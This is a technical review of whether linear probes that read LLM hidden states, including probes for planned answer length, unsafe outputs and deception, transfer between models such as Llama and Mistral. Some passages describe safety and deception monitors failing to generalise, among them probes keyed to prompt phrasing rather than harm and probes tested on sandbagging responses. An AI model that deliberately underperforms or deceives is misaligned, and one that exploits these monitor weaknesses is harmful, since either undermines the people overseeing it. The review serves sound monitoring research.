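On the trivia questions, anchors raised the average AUC of probes transferred between Llama and Mistral from 0.480 to 0.940. The table gives some of these results and those for a safety task, in which each model answered prompts from BeaverTails or Toxic-chat, two collections that include harmful requests. Meta's classifier Llama Guard labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. The safety probes read the hidden states of the answer itself, so they don't test plan information.

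| What the probe predicts | Direction | Unchanged | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen option, SciQ | Llama → Mistral | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Chosen option, TruthfulQA (four options) | Mistral → Llama | 0.389 | 0.959 |
| Correct option, SciQ | Llama → Mistral | 0.196 | 0.975 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | Mistral → Llama | 0.501 | 0.629 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | Llama → Mistral | 0.558 | 0.829 |
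| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | Mistral → Llama | 0.487 | 0.429 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | Mistral → Llama | 0.444 | 0.824 |

On BeaverTails, Llama's probe works on Mistral, but Mistral's probe fails on Llama. Mistral's probe also did badly on most of the other models tested, which suggests that the problem is the probe, not Llama. Mistral gave more unsafe answers than any other model (12.2%, against 2.0% to 6.6%), but AUC doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are, so the rate alone can't explain the failure. All the BeaverTails figures are rough, because the other models' test sets of 200 prompts each contained only about 4 to 13 unsafe answers.

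Bakker and Louizos then tested every pairing of six chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each target, they also picked the source probe that did best on the remaining models, which requires no labels from the target. The next table shows the results for these selected probes. The mathematics figures come from a separate group of four models, where the probes predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether it will be correct.

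| What the probe predicts | Anchored probe trained on the target | Transferred anchored probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen option, six question sets | 0.996–1.000 | 0.983–0.999 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

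AUC understates the practical loss from transfer in some cases. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of safe BeaverTails answers, the target model's own probe catches 82.0% of the unsafe ones, while the transferred probe catches 63.5%.

The chosen option counts as plan information in a minimal sense, because the model hasn't written it yet. Transfer is close to perfect, and it stayed at 0.986 or above on three models outside the group. But the option is a single letter that the model is just about to write, so the last layers have to represent it anyway. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether probes would transfer for an answer's length, or for an animal that appears twenty words later.

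The TruthfulQA results suggest that transferred probes detect the option a model chooses rather than the correct one. Transferred probes for the *correct* option failed on Llama-3.2-3B, with an average AUC of 0.464, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B chose the correct option only 55.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Probes for the *chosen* option had an average AUC of 0.970 over the six targets without any selection of sources, so even the worst target must have averaged at least 0.82.

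A plausible explanation is that a probe trained to find the correct option in an accurate model mostly learns to detect the model's choice, since the two rarely differ. On a model that often chooses wrongly, the probe would still detect the choice, but that choice would often not be the correct option. Bakker and Louizos don't test this explanation, but they report a rank correlation of 0.976 between a target model's accuracy and the AUC of the probes moved to it. Their results for Llama models of different sizes also fit the explanation. A correct-option probe trained on a model with one billion parameters had a higher AUC on a model with 70 billion (0.948) than on the model it was trained on (0.682). In the opposite direction, the AUC was 0.505.

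The mathematics probes come closer to predicting a distant outcome, but they are less reliable. They transferred well within the group of four but failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where the AUC was 0.524. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787, so the information was present. Unlike the other models in this test, GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its components. Bakker and Louizos suggest this may contribute to the failure, but they can't separate it from other differences. Trivia probes transferred to the same model successfully, so success with one property doesn't guarantee success with another, even for a fixed pair of models.

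### What models share in planning a whole answer

Dong and colleagues compared models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on attributes of a whole answer, such as its length or the animal in a story. They report that models "share certain planning patterns", and describe similarities in which layers suit each attribute and how complex the probes need to be.

Dong and colleagues tested chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families. Larger models gave better predictions within each family, but size did not predict which of two models from different families would do better.

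These comparisons use separate probes for each model, so they don't show whether the models share directions. A rotated copy of Llama would have the same profile over the layers as the original and need probes of exactly the same size, yet the original's probes would fail on it. Two models could also have the same profile but encode answer length in ways that no rotation could align. The comparisons indicate only that the models compute similar information about the coming answer at similar depths.

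Transferring nonlinear probes like these would also take extra care. Bakker and Louizos tried small neural networks on the safety task, using anchors. When they rescaled the target model's angles with averages and spreads from the source model, the AUC was only 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. Rescaling with the target's own anchors raised it to 0.765 and 0.780. The linear probes barely changed in a similar comparison, so a nonlinear plan probe could fail just because the scales don't match.

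### What fitted maps carry

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families: Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. The models in each pair had the same tokeniser and training data. Chen and colleagues used ordinary web text to fit the maps, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

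On eight classification data sets, a linear probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model worked about as well on mapped hidden states from the 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained directly on the larger model. But the maps lost some information. When the larger model continued from the smaller model's mapped hidden states, its average next-token prediction loss was 3.99, compared with 3.14 normally and 3.60 for the smaller model alone.

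The losses were uneven. For GPT-2, Chen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into features much as Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders do for part of a layer. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the meaning but keep the structure. Features that stayed active on the rewritten sentences, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well. Features tied to meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. In Gemma-2, they mapped steering vectors that make a model answer in a given language. These worked well for some languages, generally the more common ones, and hardly at all for others. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that a map preserves a particular plan direction.

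Rotations can carry information between models with much less in common. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied small models, each trained on its own text in a single language. They ran pairs of models on about 5,000 translated sentences, fitted maps on 80% of them and tested on the rest. After a Procrustes rotation, the nearest hidden state in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a map. An affine map's outputs were closer to the target's hidden states on average, but it found the correct translation less often, at 81.4%. A small neural network found it 80.9% of the time.

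Zhou and colleagues then used the same rotations, without refitting them, in a patching test. For example, they took the English model's hidden state at the last part of a country's name in "The capital of France is", rotated it, and substituted it for another country's hidden state in a German prompt. They counted a patch as successful if it made the first country's capital more likely. Patches from the English model into models of five other languages succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% for patches from within the target model. Random vectors with the source model's mean and covariance succeeded about 50% of the time, and unrotated hidden states succeeded less than 50% of the time.

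These figures are slightly inflated because Zhou and colleagues chose the first patched layer separately for each language to give the best results. With a fixed starting layer, the English–German rotation still beat random vectors on all seven kinds of fact, and the difference was clear on the four with the most examples. A success means only that the new capital became more likely, and the model may not have gone on to write it.

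A more demanding preregistered test had mostly negative results. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small neural networks to map hidden states between models, put the mapped state for a question into the target model's neutral prompt, and let the target write freely. A trial succeeded if, of 20 candidates, the text was closest to the original question, measured using the target's hidden states.

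| Source → target | Correct match for the mapped hidden state | Success after writing | Success with a different question's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The one positive result rests on 7 successes in 30 trials, with a corrected p-value of 0.047. The trials used only 10 questions, three times each, so this p-value is probably too low. The failures on Mistral may be due to the choice of layer or the low numerical precision at which the model ran. They still show that a mapped state can carry enough information to identify a question and have no measurable effect on what the target model writes. Even in the successful pair, the text was usually about a related topic rather than the question itself. For instance, the mapped state for a question about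 a bicycle's wheels led to text about how many legs animals have.

### Does the map do the work?

The main objection to mapped transfer is that fitting a map on enough paired data may create the structure that the map appears to reveal. An affine map between two models with 4,096 dimensions has about 16.8 million parameters. With 4,097 or fewer paired inputs, it can usually map any set of hidden states exactly onto any other, so a good fit on those inputs is not evidence that the models share structure.

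Testing on new inputs solves that problem but not a deeper one. Suppose a researcher fits M by least squares to turn the target's hidden states X into the source's hidden states Y, leaving out c for simplicity. The solution is Mᵀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. A source probe with weights w then becomes a target probe with weights

Mᵀw = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Yw)

Here Yw is the list of scores that the source probe gives the paired inputs. The formula is that of a linear regression predicting those scores from the target's hidden states. Moving a probe through this kind of map is therefore the same as labelling the paired inputs with the source probe and training a new probe on the target.

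With enough varied inputs, transferring a probe through a map will work whenever both models encode the property linearly, even if they organise everything else differently. Success is good evidence that the target model holds the information, but weak evidence that the two models represent it in the same way. A plan probe's labels are also predictions of what the source model, not the target, will write. A neural network used as a map, like the one Cárdenas Piepereit trained, could do some of the computation itself, just as a nonlinear probe can.

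One remedy is to fit the map on text unrelated to the property, as Chen and colleagues did with web text and Zhou and colleagues with translated sentences. The map then has less opportunity to learn that property specifically, so successful transfer is more convincing. Failed transfer is harder to interpret, however, because the property may hardly vary in the unrelated text. For example, fitting a map on encyclopedia articles might not require it to preserve a signal for how long a chat answer will be.

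Restricting the map to rotations is a stronger safeguard because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't create clusters or stretch a faint difference into a large one. Zhou and colleagues found translations more reliably with rotations than with freer maps, which suggests that the models' hidden states had similar shapes. But a rotation in 4,096 dimensions still has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. In so many dimensions, a few hundred unrelated hidden states can be almost at right angles to one another, and a rotation can carry any such set close to any other. Testing the map therefore still requires inputs left out of the fitting and a comparison with a rotation fitted on wrongly paired inputs.

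Comparing randomly initialised models tests whether the resemblance comes from training. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2-0.5B with Google's FLAN-T5 using two common measures of similarity. At the middle layers, the score based on a Procrustes rotation was 0.95 for untrained versions of the two models and only 0.11 to 0.12 for the trained ones. The other measure, centred kernel alignment, was similarly misleading. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. A measure that compares only which examples are nearest neighbours scored the trained models higher, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones.

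A high similarity score is therefore not evidence of learned structure without a comparison to an untrained network. A similar control for probes would fit the same map to an untrained target model and test whether the probe transfers. Untrained networks still carry information about the words in the prompt, so a probe that transferred would be relying on those words and the map.

Testing on concepts or data not used in the fitting gives further protection. The seven kinds of fact in Zhou and colleagues' patching test were not used in the fitting. Bakker and Louizos changed both the data set and the model but kept the anchors and labels from the original data. Their probes for correct mathematical solutions had an AUC of 0.705 on GSM8K, compared with 0.630 for ordinary probes when only the data set changed. Safety probes moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat fell to an AUC of 0.651.

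Anchors avoid most of the objection because they involve no fitting on the target. The method supplies only the correspondence between anchors in the two models. Bakker and Louizos tested how much this matters by hiding the identities of 600 anchors and trying to recover them solely from the distances between anchors within each model. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Safety probes had an average AUC of 0.790 with the recovered matches, 0.832 with the true identities, and 0.548 with random matches. The matching used no paired data, so the two models must arrange the anchors somewhat similarly.

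The resemblance was much weaker between families. On Toxic-chat, the procedure matched 46.8% of anchors within a family but only 5.3% between Llama and the Mistral or Qwen models. For the cross-family pairs, the AUC was 0.688 with the recovered matches, 0.846 with the true matches and 0.574 with random ones. So even without a fitted map, more than half of the gain over random matches came from giving the method the true matches.

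## Telling a shared plan representation from correlated features

Suppose a plan probe does transfer to another model, either unchanged or through a map. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The probe predicts the source model's plan from the source model's hidden states.
2. The same probe predicts the target model's plan from the target model's hidden states.
3. So the two models share a representation of the plan.

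The first two statements can be true even if the conclusion is false, because both models receive the same prompts. If both models give long answers to requests for proofs and short answers to questions about capital cities, a probe that detects mathematics will predict answer length in both. The models then share a representation of mathematics. They may also share one of answer length, but the probe's success isn't evidence that they do.

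The argument also requires that the probe isn't detecting some other feature that predicts both models' plans. This is hard to establish because topic, difficulty, wording and prompt length can all affect what a model writes. The problem is worst for a base model and its successor, which write in similar ways and probably represent topic similarly too. Controls on a fitted map don't help, since even a perfect map would carry over topic information.

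### Prompts on which the models disagree

When two models have different plans for the same prompt, a feature of the prompt can't fully predict both plans, so these prompts should be the central test. In an invented example, two models each give a long or short answer to 1,000 prompts. They agree on 800 prompts and disagree on 200.

Suppose a probe only uses features of the prompt to guess the source model's usual choice, and is right 90% of the time. On the 800 agreements, it is therefore right about the target 720 times. On the 200 disagreements, the target does the opposite of the source, so the probe is right about the target only when it is wrong about the source, which happens 20 times. In total, it predicts the target correctly 740 times out of 1,000, or 74%.

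A probe that reads the target's plan with 74% accuracy, whether or not the two models agree, would also make 740 correct predictions out of 1,000. A probe that detects a topic with the same effect on both models might be right in 85% of the cases where the models agree, but it can be right in only half of the cases where they disagree.

| What the probe detects | 800 agreements | 200 disagreements | All 1,000 prompts |
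|---|---|---|---|
| The source model's usual choice | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| The target model's plan | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| A topic that affects both models equally | 85% | 50% | 78% |

The disagreements distinguish all three probes, whereas overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the first two and ranks the topic probe above the one that reads the plan.

More generally, if the models agree on a share *a* of the prompts and a probe matches the source's choice with probability *p* on every kind of prompt, its accuracy on the target is

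ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

With *p* at 0.9 and agreement on 95% of prompts, this comes to 86%. A drop from 90% to 86% would look like excellent transfer, even though the probe contains no information specific to the target's plan.

An R1 distillation usually writes much more than the chat version of the same model, so it would give the long answer on nearly every disagreement about length. A probe that always predicted "long" would score close to 100% on the distillation. One solution is to call an answer long if it exceeds the median length of that model's own answers. Another is to take pairs of prompts that the two models order differently, where the source writes more for one and the target writes more for the other, and count how often the probe's scores follow the target's order.

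Disagreements also tend to occur on borderline prompts, where any probe does worse, so the transferred probe's accuracy on them should be compared with that of a probe trained on the target and tested on the same prompts, not with its own overall accuracy. If the models sample their answers at random, some disagreements are due to chance, so it helps to run each model several times and keep the prompts on which its choice is stable. There also have to be enough disagreements to estimate accuracy precisely. With 200, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 50% is about 7 percentage points, and with 20 it is about 22. Successors that barely differ from their base, like those Tsatsos set aside, may produce too few.

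Other tests address parts of the same problem:

| Test | What it rules out | What could still explain a success |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | cues that the chosen reader can find in the words | cues that only a better reader would find |
| Shuffled labels or a control task | memorised examples | any correlated feature |
| Removing what surface features predict | linear effects of the listed features | unlisted features and nonlinear effects |
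| Holding out whole groups of tasks | cues that work only within one task | cues common to all tasks, such as difficulty |
| Another model's hidden states | whatever the other model can infer from the prompt | correlates specific to the target, such as its confidence |
| Erasing or patching the direction | a signal that has no effect on the output | a feature other than the plan that affects the output |

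### Comparing a model's hidden states with another model's

The closest published work to the disagreement test is *Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026). They asked whether a model's hidden states contain information about its coming answer that other models' hidden states lack. For each question, they recorded whether each of three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) answered correctly. They then trained two kinds of linear probe to predict whether a given model would be right. One kind used that model's own hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer, and the other used a different model's hidden states at the same point.

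Gemma's hidden states are computed without access to Llama, so they can help predict Llama's success only through something both models can work out from the question. On the full test sets, this shared information accounted for nearly all of the predictive power of Llama's own hidden states. With the larger Qwen3-32B added as a competitor, the AUC from Llama's own hidden states minus the best competitor's AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.002 on three sets of factual questions.

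Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage of using a model's own hidden states. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that detected when Gemma would succeed was usually right about Llama too. On the factual questions where the models disagreed, Llama's own hidden states had an advantage of 0.018 to 0.032 in AUC averaged over layers, and 0.030 to 0.065 at the best layer. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth. On mathematics problems, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage, even where the models disagreed.

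Llama is right on a disagreement exactly when the other model is wrong, so a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to detect the other model's failures and reverse the prediction. The probes in this study were therefore trained on all the questions, though they were tested only on the disagreements.

Whether the coming answer will be correct is only one kind of plan information, if it is one at all. Still, the results suggest that a high transfer score may mean little. If most of the predictable variation comes from the question, a transferred probe can perform nearly as well as the target's own probe without detecting anything specific to the target. The lack of an advantage in mathematics is especially relevant for the Llama family, because most of the R1 distillation's training data was mathematics and programming.

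The comparison is harder to interpret for a base model and its successor. If the Llama base's hidden states predicted the distilled model's answers as well as the distilled model's own did, both models might be detecting the same features of the prompt, or the base might already compute much of the plan that the distilled model carries out. A third, unrelated model would help decide between these explanations. If its hidden states predicted the answers equally well, features of the prompt would be the better explanation.

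Research on introspection faces a similar problem. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a test in which a model counts as introspective if it predicts properties of its own outputs better than another model can from the same prompt. One objection is that the model might work out internally what it would answer and then infer the property from that answer. This objection applies to claims about introspection but not to claims about plans, because a model that works out its answer before writing it has plan information.

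But *Can LLMs Introspect?* also reports that, in the tests it covers, a linear probe on the *input embeddings* performed as well as the models. Input embeddings are the vectors that represent each token before any layer has processed them, so the probe's input was little more than the words. A probe on input embeddings takes little compute and can serve as a baseline for plan probes too.

### When a property and its correlate conflict

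Even if a probe predicts the target's plan where the models disagree, it may be detecting a feature specific to the target that only correlates with the plan. For example, a problem that is hard for Llama may be easy for its distillation, so how hard a problem is *for that model* could predict the length of its answer. Distinguishing the plan from its correlate requires prompts on which they would lead to opposite predictions.

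Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the correctness of a model's answer from the model's own judgement of it. Probes can often distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but a model also tends to judge its correct answers correct. Lu had four chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B, answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times each. Lu then picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, separately asked the model whether it believed each answer, and kept only the confident judgements. The critical cases were correct answers that the model rejected and incorrect answers that it endorsed.

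The hidden states came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked for its judgement. Lu first computed the simplest direction, the average for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones, on either mathematics or films and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, it ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers the model rejected, with an AUC between 0.567 and 0.874. The direction followed the model's judgement when that conflicted with correctness, even though the labels concerned only correctness.

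Lu then calculated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement, and tested them on the critical cases in the new domain. The self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement with an AUC of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.167 to 0.441. Correctness and self-judgement have opposite labels in every critical case, so an AUC below 0.5 for correctness means that the direction mostly followed the model's self-judgement instead. For Llama, moving from mathematics to films, the self-judgement direction had an AUC of 0.823 for self-judgement. The correctness direction had an AUC of 0.222 for correctness, which is equivalent to 0.778 for self-judgement.

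The result held up when Lu controlled for the length and probability of the answers, and neither shuffled labels nor random directions reproduced it. The critical cases are an unusual selection, so they don't reveal how often such a probe would mislead in ordinary use. They do show that a probe can transfer because of a property other than the one in its labels. (Self-judgement is arguably closer to plan information than correctness is, since it concerns what the model will say when asked.)

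The same design would suit a probe for answer length. A chat model might give a short answer to a hard question, such as whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, and a long answer to an easy request, such as to write out the numbers from 1 to 200. A probe that tracked difficulty instead of length would predict a long answer to the first and a short answer to the second. This test would still need a text-only baseline, because the wording of the second prompt reveals how long the list will be.

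### How much the words predict

A simple text-only baseline can detect malicious prompts nearly as well as a probe. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same data sets. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

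Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". One of their probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to separate AdvBench, a set of malicious prompts, from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. It was 99.5% accurate on the original prompts but classified only 20.6% of the cleaned ones as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts, the probe classified 96.0% of them as harmless. It was evidently detecting the typical phrasing of AdvBench prompts much more than harm.

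A probe like this could easily transfer to another model. Llama may still represent harm, since the result shows only that the probe could work without such a representation when all the malicious prompts were phrased alike. Tsatsos's Llama probe, which was trained on safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words, did clearly beat its text-only baseline.

Misleading wording makes the test more demanding. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect what a request requires of a model, such as looking something up, doing a calculation or making a booking. They tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests checking a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. In four model families, including Llama 3.1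 8B Instruct, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 19.55 to 23.64 percentage points.

The probes here clearly detected more than keywords, but what a request requires is still a property of the request itself. As a check, Choo and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, label each request from its text. A good enough reader with access only to the text would therefore probably match the probes. Misleading prompts can rule out surface cues without showing that a hidden state contains plan information.

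Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether a small model that lacks a fact will refuse to answer or invent something. The probes used the hidden state just before the first token of the answer. Kazei scored each probe by its margin over the best of four text-only baselines, which used the question's words, numerical features of its text, its subject area and its expected difficulty.

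The probe's margin over the best baseline was 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, 7.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama margin is within the variation between test rounds. Small margins are also biased upwards, because Kazei picked the best of many layers for the probe but only the best of four baselines. For Gemma and Qwen, the results are good evidence of plan information relative to these baselines. When the probe predicted whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the margin was 2.4 points, so a model can have plan information about one aspect of its answer and little about another.

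### Shuffled labels, surface features and new tasks

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it performs when the labels are unrelated to the hidden states. A *control task* similarly measures how well the probe does on labels it should not be able to find in the hidden states. If it does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its success on the real labels is not evidence that the hidden states encode them.

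Shuffling, however, breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the prompt, including topic and difficulty. The topic probe in the earlier example would pass, with 78% on the real labels and about 50% on shuffled ones. A stricter control shuffles labels only among prompts with the same topic and difficulty. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and get long answers 90% of the time, while the other half get them 10% of the time. Shuffling within each half preserves these rates, so a probe can still reach 90% by detecting the topic. If the probe trained on the real labels reaches 93%, only the extra 3 points need another explanation.

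Shuffling can also show that a similarity score is uninformative. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained a language model to make its hidden states resemble brain scans of people given the same sentences. A standard similarity score rose from 0.10 to 0.34. But it still reached 0.31 when the scans were matched with the wrong sentences, so most of the final score did not depend on the correspondence it was supposed to measure.

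Another approach is to subtract the part of each hidden state x that surface features predict. Let f be a list of a prompt's features, such as its length, and let B be the matrix that best predicts x from f. The researcher then trains the probe on x − Bf. This removes only the linear effects of the listed features, and it can also remove real plan information. If longer prompts cause the model to plan longer answers, subtracting the effect of prompt length also removes some information about the plan. A probe's success after the subtraction is therefore more informative than its failure.

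Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined several of these controls in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They studied symbolic planning problems, in which a sequence of actions must lead from a starting situation to a goal. They used the answers of several models to estimate the difficulty of 1,040 questions from eight tasks on two scales. They then trained linear probes to predict both values from the hidden states of two Qwen3.5 models, and tested each probe on a task left out of its training. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

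| Information used | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Hidden states after removing surface features | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Surface features alone | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Task identity | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Hidden states with shuffled difficulties | 3.99 | 4.24 |

The surface features were simple properties of the problem, such as the number of possible actions. Removing them made little difference in the smaller model, but in the larger one it eliminated about 69% of the probe's improvement over the task-identity baseline. After the removal, the larger model's probe did worse than the smaller one's. Huang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty signal gets stronger with model size, but their control suggests that much of the extra signal was related to surface features.

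The layer was chosen for its low error on the held-out tasks, which also gave the hidden states an advantage over the baselines. The task-identity baseline is weaker than it looks, because the difficulty of an unseen task can't be predicted from its name. Holding out whole tasks, rather than this baseline, prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising the task. Even with these controls, the result is not evidence of a plan, because the probes predict how hard a question is for models in general, not what this model will write.

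New tasks and data sets are also important because the effect of changing the data can be mistaken for the effect of changing the model. Tests of deception probes on five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used three data sets of honest and deceptive responses from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. On held-out examples from the data set they were trained on, the probes had an average AUC between 0.88 and 0.91. On the other data sets, *within the same model*, the average AUC over 30 tests was 0.468. The Llama probe trained on role-playing dialogues had an AUC of 0.157 on examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which means that in most pairs it gave the honest response a higher deception score than the deceptive one.

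All the responses came from a larger Llama model, so these probes did not predict what the tested models would write themselves. As with the length probes for Llama, which also did badly on some new data sets, a probe's failure on new data is evidence about the new model only if the probe works on that data in the old model.

### Erasing and patching

Patching distinguished models that used the rhyme information at the line break from models in which it was decodable but not used. Interventions are less able to rule out correlated features, because topic and difficulty also affect the output. For example, the vectors that lengthened the reasoning of R1 distillations may have represented difficulty rather than a plan for its length.

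An intervention may also change only the start of an answer. Kazei added a refusal direction to Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state on questions where the model would otherwise have invented an answer. At a suitable strength, every response opened like a refusal, but only about a third ended up as refusals, and the rest went back to supplying an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing the hidden state, also led to a refusal about a third of the time. The direction seems to influence the opening phrase more than a plan for the whole answer. Forcing the first words is therefore a useful control for any plan direction that is supposed to affect more than the opening.

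*Erasing* a direction removes information from the hidden states. The simplest version replaces each hidden state x with x − (w·x)w, where w is a unit vector along the direction, so that the score w·x becomes zero for every input. If the model uses the direction, erasing it should change the model's behaviour more than erasing a random direction does.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried both kinds of intervention on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with medical exam questions. A probe on the hidden state at the end of a wrong answer predicted whether the model usually got that question right with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. None of 29 ways of steering with directions like the probe's reliably corrected the answers. But erasing the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage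 points, while erasing random directions raised it by only 0.3 points on average.

Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with the computation the model needs to answer the questions. By Liu's estimate, 88% of the direction overlaps with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers. So the damage shows that something along the direction matters, but not that the model uses the specific signal the probe was trained to detect. Erasing a plan direction has the same limitation, so its effect needs to be compared with the effects of erasing topic, difficulty and random directions.

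### Failed transfer despite a shared representation

A probe can also fail to transfer between two models that share a representation of the plan. Mismatched coordinates, layers and thresholds are familiar causes, and controls for correlated features reveal others.

A probe may fail to transfer because it was never good enough on its source. Rahbar trained probes to detect errors in subject–verb agreement in 17 languages, all in the same multilingual model, and applied each language's probe to the other languages. Accuracy fell as the languages became less similar in structure, with a correlation of −0.66. However, the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five languages most distant from the rest, were no better than chance even in their own language. Their failure in other languages therefore doesn't show that the model represents grammar differently in distant languages.

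Without the four languages, the correlation was −0.47. Leaving them out also narrows the range of distances, which would itself weaken a correlation, so Rahbar doesn't claim to know how much of the original trend came from weak probes. Comparisons between language models could have the same problem. If plan probes work badly in small models, and small models also resemble the target least, transfer will appear to decline as models become less similar to the target, whether or not they share a plan representation.

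The number of independent cases also matters, and it is smaller than the number of pairs. Seventeen languages make 272 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 32 of them. In a related test, Rahbar measured whether steering across languages worked less well between more distant languages. The p-value was 0.0006 when the pairs were treated as independent and 0.155 when the languages were treated as the units. Similarly, the 30 ordered pairs that Bakker and Louizos compared come from only six chat models in three families.

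Directions that look different can also serve the same function, as in the earlier example of redundant coding. Liu found a cosine of only 0.44 between the directions for medical and science questions. Yet a probe trained on the medical questions had a balanced accuracy of 61.4% on the science questions, where chance is 50% and a probe trained on science questions reached 70.0%. Kazei used three methods to find refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B. The angles between these directions ranged from 50° to 81°, but a push along any of them turned most invented answers into refusal openings. Angles this large between two models' directions are therefore weak evidence that the models represent a plan differently.

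Finally, a probe can fail to transfer because it relied on a correlated feature. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the first represents the topic and the second represents the plan in exactly the same way in both models. In the source model, topic and plan nearly always match, and the topic number is less noisy, so training gives it almost all the weight. In the target model, the plan no longer depends on the topic. The probe's AUC then drops to about 0.5, although a probe that used the plan number would have worked on both models unchanged.

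R1 distillation could cause this kind of failure, since it changed how long the model reasons and on which questions. A length probe that fails to transfer might have learned which topics got long answers from Llama, in which case its failure would only show that the distilled model gives long answers on different topics. Testing whether the models share a direction for length would require retraining the probe on Llama, using prompts where topic and length are uncorrelated, and then transferring it again.

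## Reusing a plan probe on a new model: what to check

Suppose someone has a plan probe that works on their current model, in the sense that it beats a text-only baseline on the kind of prompts it will face in use. The developer then replaces the model. It makes sense to ask four questions, in this order:

1. Does the new model descend from the old one?
2. Does the old probe, applied unchanged, do as well as a probe retrained on the new model?
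3. If not, does a map between the two models close the gap?
4. Does the result hold on prompts where the two models' plans differ?

The answers, together with a check of the probe's threshold, lead to one of five actions.

| What the tests show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The old probe matches the retrained one, including on disagreements, and its false-positive rate is on target | Reuse it |
| The same, but the false-positive rate has moved | Recalibrate: keep the weights and reset the threshold |
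| The old probe falls short, but a mapped version matches the retrained one, including on disagreements | Map, then recalibrate |
| Only the retrained probe does well, either overall or on disagreements | Retrain |
| Even the retrained probe does no better than a text-only baseline, at any layer | Abandon the probe for this model |

### Does the new model descend from the old one?

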